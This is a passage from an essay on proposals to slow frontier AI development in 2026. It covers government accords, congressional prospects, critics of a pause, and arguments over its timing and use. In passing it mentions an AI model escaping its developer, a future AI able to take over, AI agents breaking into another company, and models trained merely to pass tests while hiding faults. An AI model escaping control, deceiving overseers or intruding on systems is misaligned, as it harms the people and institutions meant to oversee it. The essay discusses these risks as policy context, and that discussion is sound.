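Governments have done less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. None of these limits how fast a company may advance. A few days earlier, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US announced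 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. These talks could lead to an agreement on pace, but the two countries hadn't announced one as of September.

The US Congress might go further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats have 56 and at least 250, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance, such as making companies protect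 their models from theft before they train more powerful ones.

### Who opposes slowing down

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". In China, Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. They had some grounds for this, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China.

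Whether the US would lose to China by slowing down depends on how Chinese companies would respond. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would also slow down somewhat. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could limit its companies' computing power, or their use of AI in research, without losing its whole lead.

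If that is right, the US could slow down by some months without a treaty, but not for the "many years" Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

American critics also worry about who would benefit. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would hurt smaller competitors, and that an international system could let foreign governments restrict what AI may say. It also cites OpenAI's 2019 decision, when Amodei was research director there, to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the feared disaster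 never happened. One false alarm is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't refute the evidence from 2026, when AI agents broke into another company.

Companies that want to slow down have a reason not to go first, because rivals could win their customers and researchers. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

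Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence.

### Now or later?

MIRI wants a halt before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, so people who wait for the right moment may miss it. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce, because there will be more chips to find and governments may have built secret data centres. Once a company has trained an AI that can automate research, stopping new training runs is no longer enough, because people could use the existing AI to find better algorithms. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

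In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefer to prepare now and slow down only if necessary. They worry about losing benefits such as new medicines. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues suggest that governments set thresholds for dangerous automation. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. Their plan avoids an unnecessary halt, but it works only if people notice when a company crosses a threshold. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

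MacAskill has argued that faster progress early on can make the intelligence explosion slower. If AI automates research while chips are scarce, companies can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so the explosion lasts longer. A delay can make it faster. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If people stopped improving software for two years but the stock kept growing at that rate, the first automated researchers would have about 11 times as many chips to run on.

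This is a strong objection to a pause that leaves chip production alone, but it is weaker if the pause also limits chips. MIRI's treaty falls between the two, because it monitors chips but lets people keep and make them. Scher and colleagues accept that a country that broke the treaty might therefore be able to build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, building superintelligence might take a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

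Speeding up early progress also leaves less time to work on weaker systems. If SAR arrives a year sooner, people lose four three-month rounds on those systems. That is worthwhile only if the slower takeoff adds more than four rounds, or if rounds on stronger systems are more useful. And if SAR is coming in 2027 anyway, people can't bring it forward by much.

Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 also depends on how much people can learn from each generation of AI. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Others use a similar argument against slowing down at all. They say alignment researchers will learn more from the next models than from today's.

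But Rodriguez points out that companies could stop at today's level while people went on using and studying the AI they have. Researchers still have plenty to learn from it. In September, for example, OpenAI didn't know why GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. The argument for waiting also applies equally to every model, because the next one will always be more informative than the current one, up to the first model that could take over. The argument would be stronger if researchers had already learned most of what they can from today's models, but Amodei thinks they are nowhere near that.

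### What would people do with the time?

An extra year or two allows four to eight three-month rounds of correction, and the ten years in Plan A allow 40. A complete halt would also stop the drift. But extra rounds don't help with a fault that nobody can see. If developers gain a year and spend it training their models to pass existing tests, a hidden fault may survive all four rounds. If they instead spend six months building a test that reveals the fault, they have only two rounds left, but they might repair it.

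So far, much of the work has gone into security. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used its delay partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These fixes make it harder for thieves to steal a model, and perhaps for the model to escape, but they don't change the model's goals. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work. The reassignment may matter more than the six-week delay if those employees stay in their new roles.

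After the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies should use the extra time to add serious preventative controls, and that these still seemed to be missing. He also wanted the whole industry to slow down in a way that others could predict and verify.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time would be enough, mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks a year or two of good work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doesn't think people are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping on the research. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would rather end the pause when certain conditions are met than on a fixed date. One possible condition is that alignment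 researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems they set themselves. But they would have done that work on AI too weak to take over, so they would still need to succeed on the first try with an AI that could.
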